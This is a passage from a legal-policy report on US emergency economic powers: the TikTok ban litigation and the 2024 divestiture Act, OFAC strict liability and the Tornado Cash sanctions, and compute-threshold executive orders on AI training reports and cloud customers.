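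The government contended that the amendment protects informational materials only from measures that target them. Beetlestone answered that Congress had rejected this idea in 1988. Officials had until then defended restrictions on foreign publications as incidental to ordinary trade sanctions, and Congress added the word "indirectly" to stop them. Beetlestone judged the ban by its effect, which would have been to prevent 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with each other and with some 600 million users abroad. ASIL Insights (2021), a publication of the American Society of International Law, points out that she looked past the government's insistence that it was regulating only business transactions.

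She also rejected the argument that courts could not review the ban at all, because the 1982 decision on the exported laser mirrors had left judges free to check whether a president's measures stay within the statute.

On December 7 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in a second opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), blocked the four remaining prohibitions and read "indirectly" differently. Nichols held that a measure regulates something indirectly if controlling it is one of the measure's goals, even when the measure works through banks or internet hosts. If controlling it is not a goal, any harm to it is incidental, and IEEPA allows that. He drew this from *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), in which an appeals court let the government restrict travel to Cuba although the rule kept a businessman from arranging to import political posters. The restriction was meant to deny Cuba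 hard currency and make a political statement against its government, so its effect on poster imports was incidental.

Nichols illustrated the difference with a newspaper. The government might lawfully shut down the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs with its papers, but it could not use IEEPA to shut the newspaper down to keep out Russian propaganda, even by cutting off its ink. The TikTok ban was like the second case, because Commerce's own memorandum listed stopping propaganda as a goal, along with keeping user data from China, and counted text, images, video and audio as data.

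In a future case, an administration could satisfy Nichols's reading by writing a narrower memorandum, for example about hacking, and keeping to that purpose. But careful drafting would not help under Beetlestone's reading if the order still closed a service that millions of people used to exchange information.

The government had done better in older cases about software. Casey and colleagues describe *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who marketed chemical engineering software to Iranian entities. The court accepted a Treasury rule that denies protection to materials not "fully created and in existence" when a deal is made. Beetlestone read the decision as separating custom-made work for one buyer from material produced for a wide audience, and put TikTok's videos in the second group. An AI model's answers are harder to classify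 because the model generates them separately for each user, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models raises that question.

Nichols also based his December ruling on the ordinary law governing how agencies make decisions. Commerce's memorandum said TikTok posed a risk that could not be mitigated "barring a complete divestiture" by ByteDance, yet Ross never considered making the ban depend on whether ByteDance sold TikTok. Government lawyers conceded at the hearing that the prohibitions would have taken effect on November 12 even if the sale had gone through.

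### The orders disappear

On November 17, 2020, the Commerce Department announced that the TikTok prohibitions would not take effect while the injunctions stood. The government appealed all three cases, but Biden took office before any appeals court ruled on whether the bans were lawful. His administration asked the courts to pause the appeals, and on June 9, 2021, he revoked both orders. The appeals courts dismissed the cases that July and August.

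The orders lasted ten months without banning anything, but they did harm TikTok. The company gave the court unrebutted evidence that uncertainty about its future had already driven some creators and fans to rival platforms.

These rulings are weak precedent because they were all preliminary and came from trial judges, whose decisions do not bind other courts. A future president could try again with a better evidentiary record, using the 2019 emergency, which remained in force. But two judges independently found that the Berman Amendment probably protects an app whose main function is to carry its users' videos, and in the Washington case the government did not dispute that those videos were informational materials.

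Biden's revocation also left the August 14 divestment order in place. ByteDance spent more than a year negotiating with CFIUS over a plan to store American users' data with Oracle, a US cloud company, and to let outsiders inspect TikTok's code. Officials concluded in 2022 that the plan would not protect the data well enough. After both the emergency order and the attempt at a negotiated settlement had failed, members of Congress began to write bills.

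### What Congress required in 2024

In 2023 a House committee approved a bill to amend IEEPA so that the Berman Amendment would no longer protect sensitive personal data, but the bill did not become law. Congress instead enacted a separate statute, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The House passed it by 360 to 58 and the Senate by 79 to 18, in a package with military aid to Ukraine and Israel. Biden signed it on April 24, 2024.

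The Act barred app stores from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States, and barred hosting services from enabling this, unless ByteDance first completed a "qualified divestiture". ByteDance had 270 days, until January 19, 2025. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but had to certify to Congress that there was a path to a sale, significant progress and binding legal agreements in place. A sale counted only if the president determined that it ended the foreign adversary's control. It also had to rule out any continuing operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

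As in 2020, the duty fell on TikTok's suppliers. An app store or host that broke the law faced a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who gained access to the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users by then, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. TikTok itself faced a penalty of $500 per user if it refused to give users a copy of their data before a ban. Only the attorney general could sue to collect either penalty.

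TikTok was the Act's immediate target, but the president can also apply it to other large apps under the control of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. He must first give public notice and send Congress a report explaining the threat. Companies can bring challenges only in the D.C. Circuit and have to do so within fixed deadlines.

### Why the Act survived

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of creators sued. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Act on December 6, 2024, and rejected, among other claims, an argument that Congress had unconstitutionally punished a company by name. The Supreme Court heard the case on January 10, 2025, and decided *TikTok v. Garland* without dissent a week later, two days before the deadline.

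Part of the explanation is that the TikTok injunctions of 2020 rested mainly on limits that Congress had placed on the president's power under IEEPA. Congress does not need IEEPA to pass a law, so the Berman Amendment and the exception for personal communications did not apply to the 2024 law. The requirement to consider alternatives did not apply either, because it binds only agencies. The remaining ground for a challenge was the Constitution, on which Beeler had relied in ruling for WeChat's users.

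The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They held that the Act did not target particular content and therefore had to meet only intermediate scrutiny. That test requires an important government interest and a restriction that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court found that preventing China from collecting the data of 170 million Americans was an important interest. It said the government could reasonably infer that China might use ByteDance to get the data, even if it had not yet done so. TikTok proposed less drastic remedies, but the justices left the choice of remedy to Congress.

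The government had also defended the Act as protection against covert manipulation of what users saw. The Court did not rely on this argument, because it found that Congress would have passed the Act over data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the Court was right not to endorse the manipulation argument. The government has a much harder case when it restricts a service because of the ideas the service might spread, and it would face the same difficulty if it restricted a foreign AI model that officials accuse of propaganda.

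Beeler had applied a similar test to WeChat and reached the opposite result, but she was considering an outright ban, whereas the 2024 Act let TikTok keep operating under a new owner. Nichols had criticized Commerce in 2020 for not making its ban conditional on a failed sale, a condition the 2024 Act included. The government also had a fuller record in the TikTok case, including the failed negotiations with ByteDance. Congress's action was therefore not the only reason TikTok lost. A better-drafted emergency order might also have passed the First Amendment test, though it would still have had to comply with the Berman Amendment.

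### A year without enforcement

TikTok shut down its US service on the evening of January 18, 2025, although Biden's officials had said they would leave enforcement to the next administration. Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020 but now wanted to save it, promised an order protecting its suppliers, and service returned on January 19. He signed the order the following day, directing the attorney general not to enforce the Act for 75 days, and then repeatedly extended the pause.

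| Order signed | Enforcement paused until |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 |
| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 |

None of these was the extension that Congress had allowed. Trump never certified that a sale was under way on the terms the Act required, and even a valid extension would have run out in April 2025. The Act remained in force throughout, but the president had instructed the only official who could enforce it not to do so.

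The first order did not reassure Apple and Google enough, and they kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 13, after the Justice Department had written to them. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the government ordinarily has five years to sue for a civil penalty, so a later attorney general might have demanded billions of dollars for conduct that Trump had encouraged. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, publicly warned companies about that liability. In further letters, Attorney General Pam Bondi told the companies that they had not broken the law and that the department was giving up any claims against them. She reasoned that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs. No court tested that theory, and it would be hard to limit to TikTok because a president could say the same of almost any law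 that affects a foreign company.

People outside the government would have struggled to get the Act enforced. It gives private parties no right to collect its penalties, and courts very rarely order the executive to bring an enforcement case. Congress could have held hearings or withheld funding, but the majorities that had passed the Act did not use those tools to make Trump apply it.

Biden's revocation of the 2020 orders ended their bans, but the 2024 Act remained law through each pause in enforcement, and another president could have enforced it at any time. That threat gave ByteDance a reason to keep negotiating and gave Trump leverage over the terms.

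### The sale

On September 25, 2025, Trump determined that a proposed joint venture would count as a qualified divestiture, and he allowed 120 days to complete it. The deal closed on January 22, 2026, a day before the last pause expired. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX, each took 15 percent of a new American company that controls US users' data and content moderation. Other investors hold most of the rest. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the Act treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary.

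It is debatable whether the arrangement satisfies the Act. The new company retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data and keeps it in Oracle's cloud, but it licensed the algorithm from ByteDance, and ByteDance's side of the business still handles advertising and online shopping in the United States. The Act forbids cooperation on the algorithm after a sale. It also lets the president judge whether a sale meets its conditions, and a competitor or user who disagrees would struggle to show the kind of personal harm that courts require before they will hear a case.

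Under the Act, ByteDance gave up majority ownership of TikTok's American operations, which the emergency orders never achieved. The change came a year late and on terms the president negotiated. Congress could expect the same result from a statute on frontier AI if only the attorney general could enforce it and only the president could decide who had complied, because both would again be free to wait.

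## The Tornado Cash sanctions and liability without fault

Fear of later penalties kept TikTok out of American app stores for weeks in early 2025, and sanctions rely on the same kind of fear. OFAC can fine a company that did not know it was breaking the rules and had tried to follow them. This strict liability gives companies good reason to stop dealing with a sanctioned target at once and study the law later. In August 2022 OFAC tested the principle in an unusual case by sanctioning Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency program that not even its developers could switch off.

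### Penalties without fault

IEEPA's civil penalty applies to "any person who commits an unlawful act", with no mention of knowledge, intent or carelessness (U.S. Code, *Penalties*, 2023). It also covers anyone who causes a violation, so a foreign company can be liable for causing an American bank to process a forbidden payment.

Congress set the maximum civil penalty for each violation at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and OFAC adjusts the fixed sum for inflation. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) raised it to $377,700. That figure still applies because OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* called off the next increase after a government shutdown left the White House budget office without the necessary price data.

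For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted willfully, which usually means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

Congress doubled the time limit for both kinds of case in April 2024, from five years to ten. According to OFAC's *Guidance on Extension of Statute of Limitations* (2024), the longer period covers any violation after April 24, 2019. OFAC can therefore penalize a December 2026 payment as late as December 2036, after three more presidential elections. Ending the emergency would not protect the company, because the National Emergencies Act preserves penalties for acts committed while an emergency was in force. Thompson Hine's *OFAC Publishes Interim Final Rule Extending Recordkeeping Requirement to 10 Years* (2024) explains that companies must also keep their records for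 ten years instead of five. The penalty for failing to do so can reach $73,011.

The penalties for breaking export controls are similar. ECRA sets the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, and inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum to $374,474 by 2025. Willful violators face the same prison term and criminal fine as under IEEPA. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the government could impose civil export penalties without proving knowledge. Some export rules, however, apply only to a seller who knows or has reason to know of a forbidden use.

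Unlike IEEPA, ECRA lets BIS bar a violator from exporting at all, which could cost a chipmaker or an AI developer far more than a fine. However, the 2024 extension of IEEPA's time limit did not cover ECRA.

### How OFAC arrives at a figure

OFAC rarely seeks the maximum penalty. Under its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009), officials calculate a penalty starting from whether the case was "egregious" and whether the company reported itself. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, willful or reckless conduct and awareness of the conduct weigh most in deciding whether a case is egregious. Officials also consider the harm to the sanctions program and the violator's circumstances, such as its size and experience. Fault therefore greatly affects the size of the penalty, even though OFAC can establish liability without it.

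| | Company reported itself | Company did not report itself |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction value, up to $188,850 per violation | An amount from OFAC's schedule, up to $377,700 per violation |
| Egregious | Half the legal maximum | The legal maximum |

The schedule in the *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* sets a starting penalty of $1,000 for any transaction worth less than that. The penalty rises to $10,000 for transactions of $1,000 or more and $25,000 for those of $10,000 or more, with further steps above. A $9,000 sale carries a starting penalty slightly above its value, while a $5 sale carries one 200 times its value. This makes the schedule especially harsh on businesses that sell cheap services to many people, as AI companies do when they charge by the request.

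OFAC can reduce the starting amount by 25 to 40 percent if a company that did not report itself cooperates substantially, and usually by up to another 25 percent for a first violation. It also considers the company's compliance program and efforts to fix the problem. In minor cases it may send only a warning letter.

A company generally loses the discount for self-reporting a payment if a bank blocks that payment and has to report it, even if the company reported it first. Banks and trade groups objected in 2008 and asked OFAC to reward any disclosure made in good faith. OFAC refused, calling a good-faith test "administratively unworkable" because officials could not tell who had acted in good faith.

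The cases of Amazon and BitPay show how the formula works. Amazon's screening software missed orders from sanctioned places, including one with an address that spelled Crimea with a K. Amazon reported the problem and paid $134,523 in 2020, half the value of the transactions, although it could in theory have been fined more than $1 billion. BitPay, which processes cryptocurrency payments, had not reported itself when it settled a case in 2021 involving 2,102 payments by buyers in places such as Iran and Cuba. The payments totaled about $129,000, and BitPay paid $507,375, nearly four times as much. That was about a quarter of what the schedule set before reductions.

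### Epsilon and Exxon

Few companies fight OFAC in court, since settling is usually cheaper. Two companies that went to court won partial protection, but neither persuaded a court that OFAC must prove fault in every case.

Epsilon Electronics, a California maker of car stereos, sent 39 shipments to a distributor in Dubai whose website indicated that it sold in Iran. OFAC fined Epsilon about $4.07 million in 2014. The rule on sales through third countries did require some fault, since it applied only if the exporter knew or had reason to know that the goods were meant for Iran. In *Epsilon Electronics v. Treasury* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that OFAC could meet this test without showing that any shipment had reached Iran. The court upheld liability for 34 shipments but found that, for the other five, OFAC had not adequately explained why it discounted emails suggesting the stereos were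 for a shop in Dubai. It sent the penalty back to OFAC, and Epsilon settled for $1.5 million in 2018.

An AI developer that sells access through foreign resellers would face the same risk under a similar rule. If a reseller's advertising showed that it served customers in a sanctioned country, OFAC would not need to trace any requests to that country.

In *Exxon Mobil v. Mnuchin* (2019), a federal district court in Texas overturned a sanctions penalty because Exxon had not had fair notice that its conduct was prohibited. The government had sanctioned Igor Sechin, the head of the Russian oil company Rosneft, but had not blocked Rosneft itself. In May 2014, Exxon signed eight documents with Rosneft, and Sechin signed them on Rosneft's behalf. OFAC called this a forbidden dealing in Sechin's services and imposed the maximum penalty, $2 million. The court found that neither the regulations nor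 officials' public statements had given Exxon fair notice that Sechin could not sign for Rosneft. OFAC had warned about a similar situation in its Burma program, but the court did not think a company had to look there for rules on Russia.

The Exxon ruling gives companies a defense when a rule is too unclear to follow, but not when they tried and failed to follow a clear one. OFAC can also remove the defense by publishing guidance before the next case. Courts may uphold sanctions even when OFAC's procedure was unlawful. WilmerHale's *Limits of IEEPA's Designation Authority* describes a case in which a court found that OFAC had violated an Oregon charity's right to due process but let the sanctions stand because it considered the error harmless.

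### A program without an operator

Ethereum is a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions, kept by a network of independent computers. Anyone can see which address sent money to which, and anyone who knows who owns an address can look up everything the owner has done with it. Tornado Cash hides the link between the sending and receiving addresses using smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that run when a user sends them an instruction.

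A user who wants to move 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, deposits it in a shared pool and receives a secret key. Later the user presents the key and withdraws 100 ether to a new address. Because many people deposit identical sums, an observer cannot easily match a withdrawal to a deposit. The method works poorly if few people use the pool, and not at all if only one person does.

The developers could originally change the pool programs, but in 2020 they gave up that ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. This left at least twenty programs that no one could alter or remove. Other parts of Tornado Cash could still be changed, including a register of "relayers", businesses that help users withdraw money for a fee.

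Some people used Tornado Cash for ordinary privacy reasons, but North Korea's Lazarus Group, which had stolen close to $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to launder stolen funds. On August 8, 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash under the 2015 emergency over malicious hacking. It listed the project's website, 37 smart contracts and an address for donations. Three months later, it replaced the listing with a longer one that also relied on an order about North Korea. OFAC did not contend that North Korea owned or controlled the software, only that Lazarus had used it.

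### Who stopped, and who came back

Companies reacted within hours. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where the developers kept their source code, removed the project and closed several contributors' accounts. Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC, the digital dollar it issues, at the listed addresses. Infura and Alchemy, which connect many applications to Ethereum, blocked requests to Tornado Cash. Some trading services also shut out people whose addresses had received money from Tornado Cash.

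An anonymous user exploited this by sending small amounts of ether through Tornado Cash to the public addresses of celebrities, including the television host Jimmy Fallon. Nobody can refuse a transfer on Ethereum, so the recipients had technically received forbidden funds without doing anything. OFAC responded that its rules applied to them but that it would not prioritize such cases.

Circle probably had no choice, since American companies must freeze a sanctioned party's property. GitHub did more than the law required. OFAC had not yet designated any of the developers personally, and on September 13 it explained that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code. GitHub restored the project in read-only form about a week later. By then Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had reposted the code on GitHub for teaching and research.

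A company hosting software that someone might connect to a sanctioned name has little to gain from waiting for such an explanation. It earns almost nothing from any one project, so even a small chance of a large penalty outweighs the income. The researchers and users who lose access bear most of the harm from an unnecessary removal, which economists would call an externality. These incentives can make a company withdraw a lawful service even when its lawyers think the service is probably allowed. In June 2026, an export order led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide.

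Tornado Cash's own pools kept running after the sanctions. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency for governments and companies, found that deposits fell 68 percent in the first 30 days. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that the sanctions reduced use immediately and lastingly, but that enough of the network's participants still processed Tornado Cash transactions to keep it working. In late 2022, most new entries on the Ethereum ledger came through intermediaries that excluded these transactions, but a user could still get one through by waiting for an entry that didn't.

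Deposits then partly recovered, and in the first half of 2024 they exceeded the total for all of 2023. Lazarus had moved to another mixer, Sinbad, but the authorities seized Sinbad's website in November 2023. Within months, investigators saw Lazarus money passing through Tornado Cash again.

The drop in lawful use made it harder for thieves to hide stolen funds, because there were fewer other transactions to mix them with. But OFAC had the least influence over the users it most wanted to stop, North Korean hackers, who had no American bank accounts to lose. The people who feared its penalties were American companies and law-abiding customers. A ban on downloading a model's published weights would probably also deter law-abiding people more than the users it was meant to stop.

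### Why the Fifth Circuit said the code was not property

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury. One, Tyler Almeida, had used the service to donate to Ukraine's war effort without exposing himself to Russian hackers. A district judge in Texas ruled for the government in 2023. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* describes the judge as giving "heightened deference" to OFAC's definition of property.

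The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on November 26, 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Willett (2024), writing for a three-judge panel, first considered whether the pools were "property" that IEEPA lets the president block. The statute does not define the word. Dictionaries from around 1977, when Congress passed the law, described property as something a person can own, and ownership normally includes a right to keep others out. No one, including the developers and the Treasury, could keep anyone out of the unchangeable pools. Even under the sanctions, the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

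The Treasury replied that OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett answered that people can own everything on OFAC's list, from bank deposits to patents, so the general words at the end could not cover a thing without an owner.

Willett also rejected each category separately. He reasoned that a contract needs at least two parties, but someone who uses the pools deals only with code. The district judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which offers a snack to anyone who puts in a coin. But unlike the pools, a vending machine has an owner who can restock, move or unplug it. Willett took "service" to mean human effort on someone's behalf, and running the pools takes none. He regarded the code as a tool that people use to obtain a service.

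The plaintiffs benefited from *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, decided five months earlier, in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The panel could therefore choose the best meaning of "property" without asking whether OFAC's was reasonable. Judges still defer to a president's claim that a foreign threat exists, but OFAC now has less room to read the statute broadly to address that threat.

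The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could sanction, or whether Tornado Cash had an interest in the code. The ruling also did not protect the parts of the system that someone could still change. Willett acknowledged "the real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside OFAC's reach, but said it was up to Congress to fix a law written before the modern internet.

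Open-weight models have a weaker claim than the Tornado Cash pools to be beyond OFAC's reach. A laboratory cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, but every copy in use runs on a computer that somebody owns and can turn off. Willett treated copyrights as property, and the laboratory may also hold a copyright in its weights, which it normally publishes under a license. API access is easier still for OFAC to reach, because a company operates the service and can refuse customers.

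OFAC would also have a simpler option with an AI company than it had with Tornado Cash, because it could designate the company itself. American officials have already threatened to do this to makers of open-weight models. The target would then clearly be a person, but a court might still have to decide whether the company had an interest in copies of its models that it no longer controlled, and whether the Berman Amendment protected those copies.

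### Delisting and prosecution

OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025. The plaintiffs wanted more, because OFAC could reimpose sanctions it had lifted voluntarily. Law360 reported on April 30 that a federal judge in Texas had permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions. In Florida, another district judge had upheld them in a suit by Coin Center, a group that advocates for cryptocurrency users. An appeals court vacated that decision after the delisting, so no higher court resolved the disagreement.

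The developers' criminal cases continued. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. American prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in 2023. OFAC also sanctioned Semenov personally that year, and its delisting of Tornado Cash did not cover him.

A New York jury convicted Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Prosecutors alleged in the sanctions charge that Storm kept operating Tornado Cash after the August 2022 designation, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. *Van Loon* does not settle that charge, which depends on what Storm did and intended as well as on whether the pools were property.

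Storm asked the judge to acquit him in September 2025, and she heard arguments in April 2026. As of late August she had not ruled, but she had set a retrial on the two unresolved charges for April 26, 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The two charges together carry up to 40 years in prison. The Block also reports that Chainalysis, which helped the government build its case, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022.

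Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* describes a bipartisan bill, introduced in Congress in February 2026, that would shield people who write code from prosecution over what others do with it. The bill, if passed, would matter to anyone who publishes software with both lawful and criminal uses. For now, a developer who reads *Van Loon* as permission to publish also has to consider Storm's conviction under a different law.

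### An invented example: a cloud company and a sanctioned laboratory

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an American cloud company hosts an open-weight model from a foreign AI laboratory. Two thousand customers each pay $40 a month to run it, so the company takes in $80,000 a month, including $16,000 in profit. OFAC designates the laboratory. The company's screening software checks customers' names but not the names of models, so nobody notices for three months. By then the company has issued 6,000 bills totaling $240,000.

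Suppose OFAC treats every bill as a separate dealing in the laboratory's property. The company could dispute that, especially if it pays the laboratory nothing, but it would be taking a risk. The legal maximum penalty is 6,000 times $377,700, or about $2.27 billion. The guidelines produce very different starting figures.

| How OFAC sees the case | Company reported itself | Company did not report itself |
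|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $120,000 | $6 million |
| Egregious | About $1.13 billion | About $2.27 billion |

An honest oversight would probably fall in the top row. If the company finds the mistake and reports it before anyone else does, it should expect to pay around $120,000, minus any reduction for its conduct. If OFAC finds out first, the starting figure is $6 million, because the schedule sets a penalty of $1,000 for each $40 bill. Substantial cooperation could reduce that to between $3.6 million and $4.5 million, and a clean record could reduce it further. BitPay's settlement suggests that the final amount might be closer to $1.5 million.

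The starting figure without self-reporting also depends on how OFAC counts transactions. If it treated each customer's three bills as one transaction, that figure would fall from $6 million to $2 million. The self-reported figure would stay at $120,000 because it depends on the amount of money involved.

The company now has to decide what else to stop selling. Other customers use models that independent programmers built by modifying the laboratory's weights. The company's lawyers think that hosting these models is probably lawful. Suppose the models also earn the company $192,000 a year in profit, and that it would face a $6 million penalty if the lawyers were wrong. The company would expect to lose money by hosting them if it put the chance of the penalty above 3.2 percent a year. Few lawyers would promise a client that the risk was lower than that, so the company drops the modified models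 too.

The company may then remove the laboratory's older models and free downloads, since checking each one would cost more than the model earns. Its customers would lose models that OFAC may never have meant to ban. The company could ask OFAC for a license or guidance, but while it waited for an answer, it would have to give up the income or accept the risk of liability.

### What strict liability offers AI policy

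An agency with a small staff can't inspect every cloud company, and under strict liability it doesn't have to. If OFAC could punish only knowing violations, companies would have a reason not to look closely at their customers. Because ignorance is no defense, they screen customers at their own expense and often report their own mistakes. In August 2022, one notice cut Tornado Cash off from much of the American technology industry in a day, without a hearing or an inspection. A government worried about a dangerous model might want that speed and accept that some companies would withdraw service unnecessarily.

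Liability without fault falls partly on people who were not careless. Someone who receives an unwanted transfer has technically broken the law, and so has a retailer whose software misses one misspelled address. Large companies cope better because they can spread the cost of lawyers and screening systems over many customers. A start-up hosting the same models must pay much of that cost with far fewer customers, so strict rules tend to push business toward the biggest providers.

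Being careful also doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid liability. OFAC has published advice on what a good compliance program contains, but following it only lowers the penalty. By contrast, a safety rule that specified which tests to run would let a developer know when it had done enough.

These problems would be worse for rules about a model's behavior than for rules about whom a company deals with. A cloud provider can check whether a laboratory is on a list, albeit with occasional mistakes, but no developer can check everything a frontier model might do once millions of people use it. If the government held developers strictly liable for any dangerous result, they could protect themselves only by withholding models or restricting them severely, an outcome some people who fear advanced AI would welcome.

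Companies that fear penalties withdraw whatever earns them little and might attract OFAC's attention, whether or not it is dangerous. In 2022, GitHub blocked the Tornado Cash source code for several weeks, even though students could safely read it. The pools used to launder money kept working during that time.

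## Orders on AI training, cloud customers and investment, 2021 to 2025

OFAC's sanctions require companies to check names against a list. Between 2021 and 2025, Trump and Biden also issued measures that targeted AI models and classified them by how much computing was used to train them. Four such measures relied on a total of three statutes, and each ended differently.

| Measure | Legal basis | Threshold, in operations | Main duty | Fate |
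|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reports (October 2023) | DPA | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Developers report on training, security and safety tests | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Cloud-customer rule (ordered January 2021, proposed January 2024) | IEEPA | 10²⁶ until Commerce set its own | Cloud companies identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | No final rule |
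| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | ECRA | 10²⁶ | Exporters of closed model weights get a license | Commerce dropped it in May 2025 |
| Investment limits (August 2023) | IEEPA, later also the DPA | 10²³ for a notice, 10²⁵ for a ban | American investors notify the Treasury of deals with Chinese AI developers, or stay out | Congress codified them in December 2025 |

### What a compute threshold measures

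A training threshold counts every operation a developer's computers perform while training a model. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. People use "compute" both for this total and for the speed of a machine. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) defines computing power as speed, in operations per second, which describes the hardware rather than the work that went into one model.

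A common rule of thumb estimates the total operations in training from the number of weights the model uses to process each token (a word or part of a word) and the number of tokens it processes in training. Each weight takes about six operations per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published both numbers for V3, the model on which it built its well-known R1. V3 uses about 37 billion weights per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

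6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ operations, yet R1, which was built on V3, came close to the best American models of early 2025. V3 also fell below the 10²⁵ threshold for the investment ban. On compute alone, an American fund could have bought a stake in DeepSeek in 2025 if it notified the Treasury.

Regulators chose compute as the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. A compute threshold also exempts small companies, which cannot afford training runs that large. But compute only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute argued in Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* that a lot of training does not by itself make a model intelligent or risky. A developer can also get around the threshold by distillation,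 which trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated because more companies cross it each year as chips improve, and models below it become more capable as training methods improve. Biden's 2023 order allowed for this by requiring the Commerce Department to update the threshold regularly.

### Reports on large training runs

Biden signed that order on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

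A company above the reporting threshold had to describe how it trained its model and kept the training secure, say who held the model's weights and how they were protected, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. The order gave the government no power to stop a training run or a release, so a company with alarming test results only had to report them.

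Because the duty fell on American companies training models at home, Biden relied on the DPA rather than IEEPA. The order did not name a provision, but Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI, that it relied on section 705 of the DPA, which lets the president collect information from industry "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Commerce announced in January 2024 that it had begun requiring the reports, but it published no rule or form. In September 2024 it proposed a regulation for quarterly reports, which it never completed.

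Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether the order was legal, arguing that the DPA exists to increase production rather than restrict it and that AI presented no national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments weak. Section 705 does not require an emergency, and they considered safety testing as much a part of manufacturing as machining a component. In 2018, BIS had used the same section to survey suppliers of the C-17 military aircraft, and more than ten pages of its report covered the suppliers' spending on physical and computer security.

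They were less comfortable with how far the order went beyond past practice. Earlier surveys, including the last BIS survey of the AI industry in 1994, had recorded an industry's condition at one moment, but Biden's order required reports indefinitely. President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. Nobody sued, so no court decided whether requiring the reports was lawful.

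The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, about a year after the reports had begun. Because Commerce had never issued a final regulation, revoking the order was enough to end the reports. A president could still use Section 705 to request the same information, but Congress had last renewed it only until September 2025 and would have had to renew it again for the reports to continue past that date.

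### Cloud customers

Trump ordered the cloud rule on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. The White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) invoked IEEPA and the 2015 emergency over malicious hacking. Foreign hackers were renting American servers so that their attacks appeared to come from inside the country. The National Security Agency may not monitor networks there, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Trump wanted cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, much as banks do.

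The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules. The law firm Steptoe warned at the time that the Biden administration might delay them. Commerce did not publish its proposal until three years after the order, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

By then Biden's AI order had given the rule a second purpose. Export controls could stop a Chinese company from buying advanced American chips, but the company could still rent the same chips through the cloud. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that BIS has issued advisory opinions since 2009 that treat cloud services as outside its export powers. IEEPA covers services as well as goods, so the government could use it to regulate cloud rentals that BIS believed the permanent export control law did not cover.

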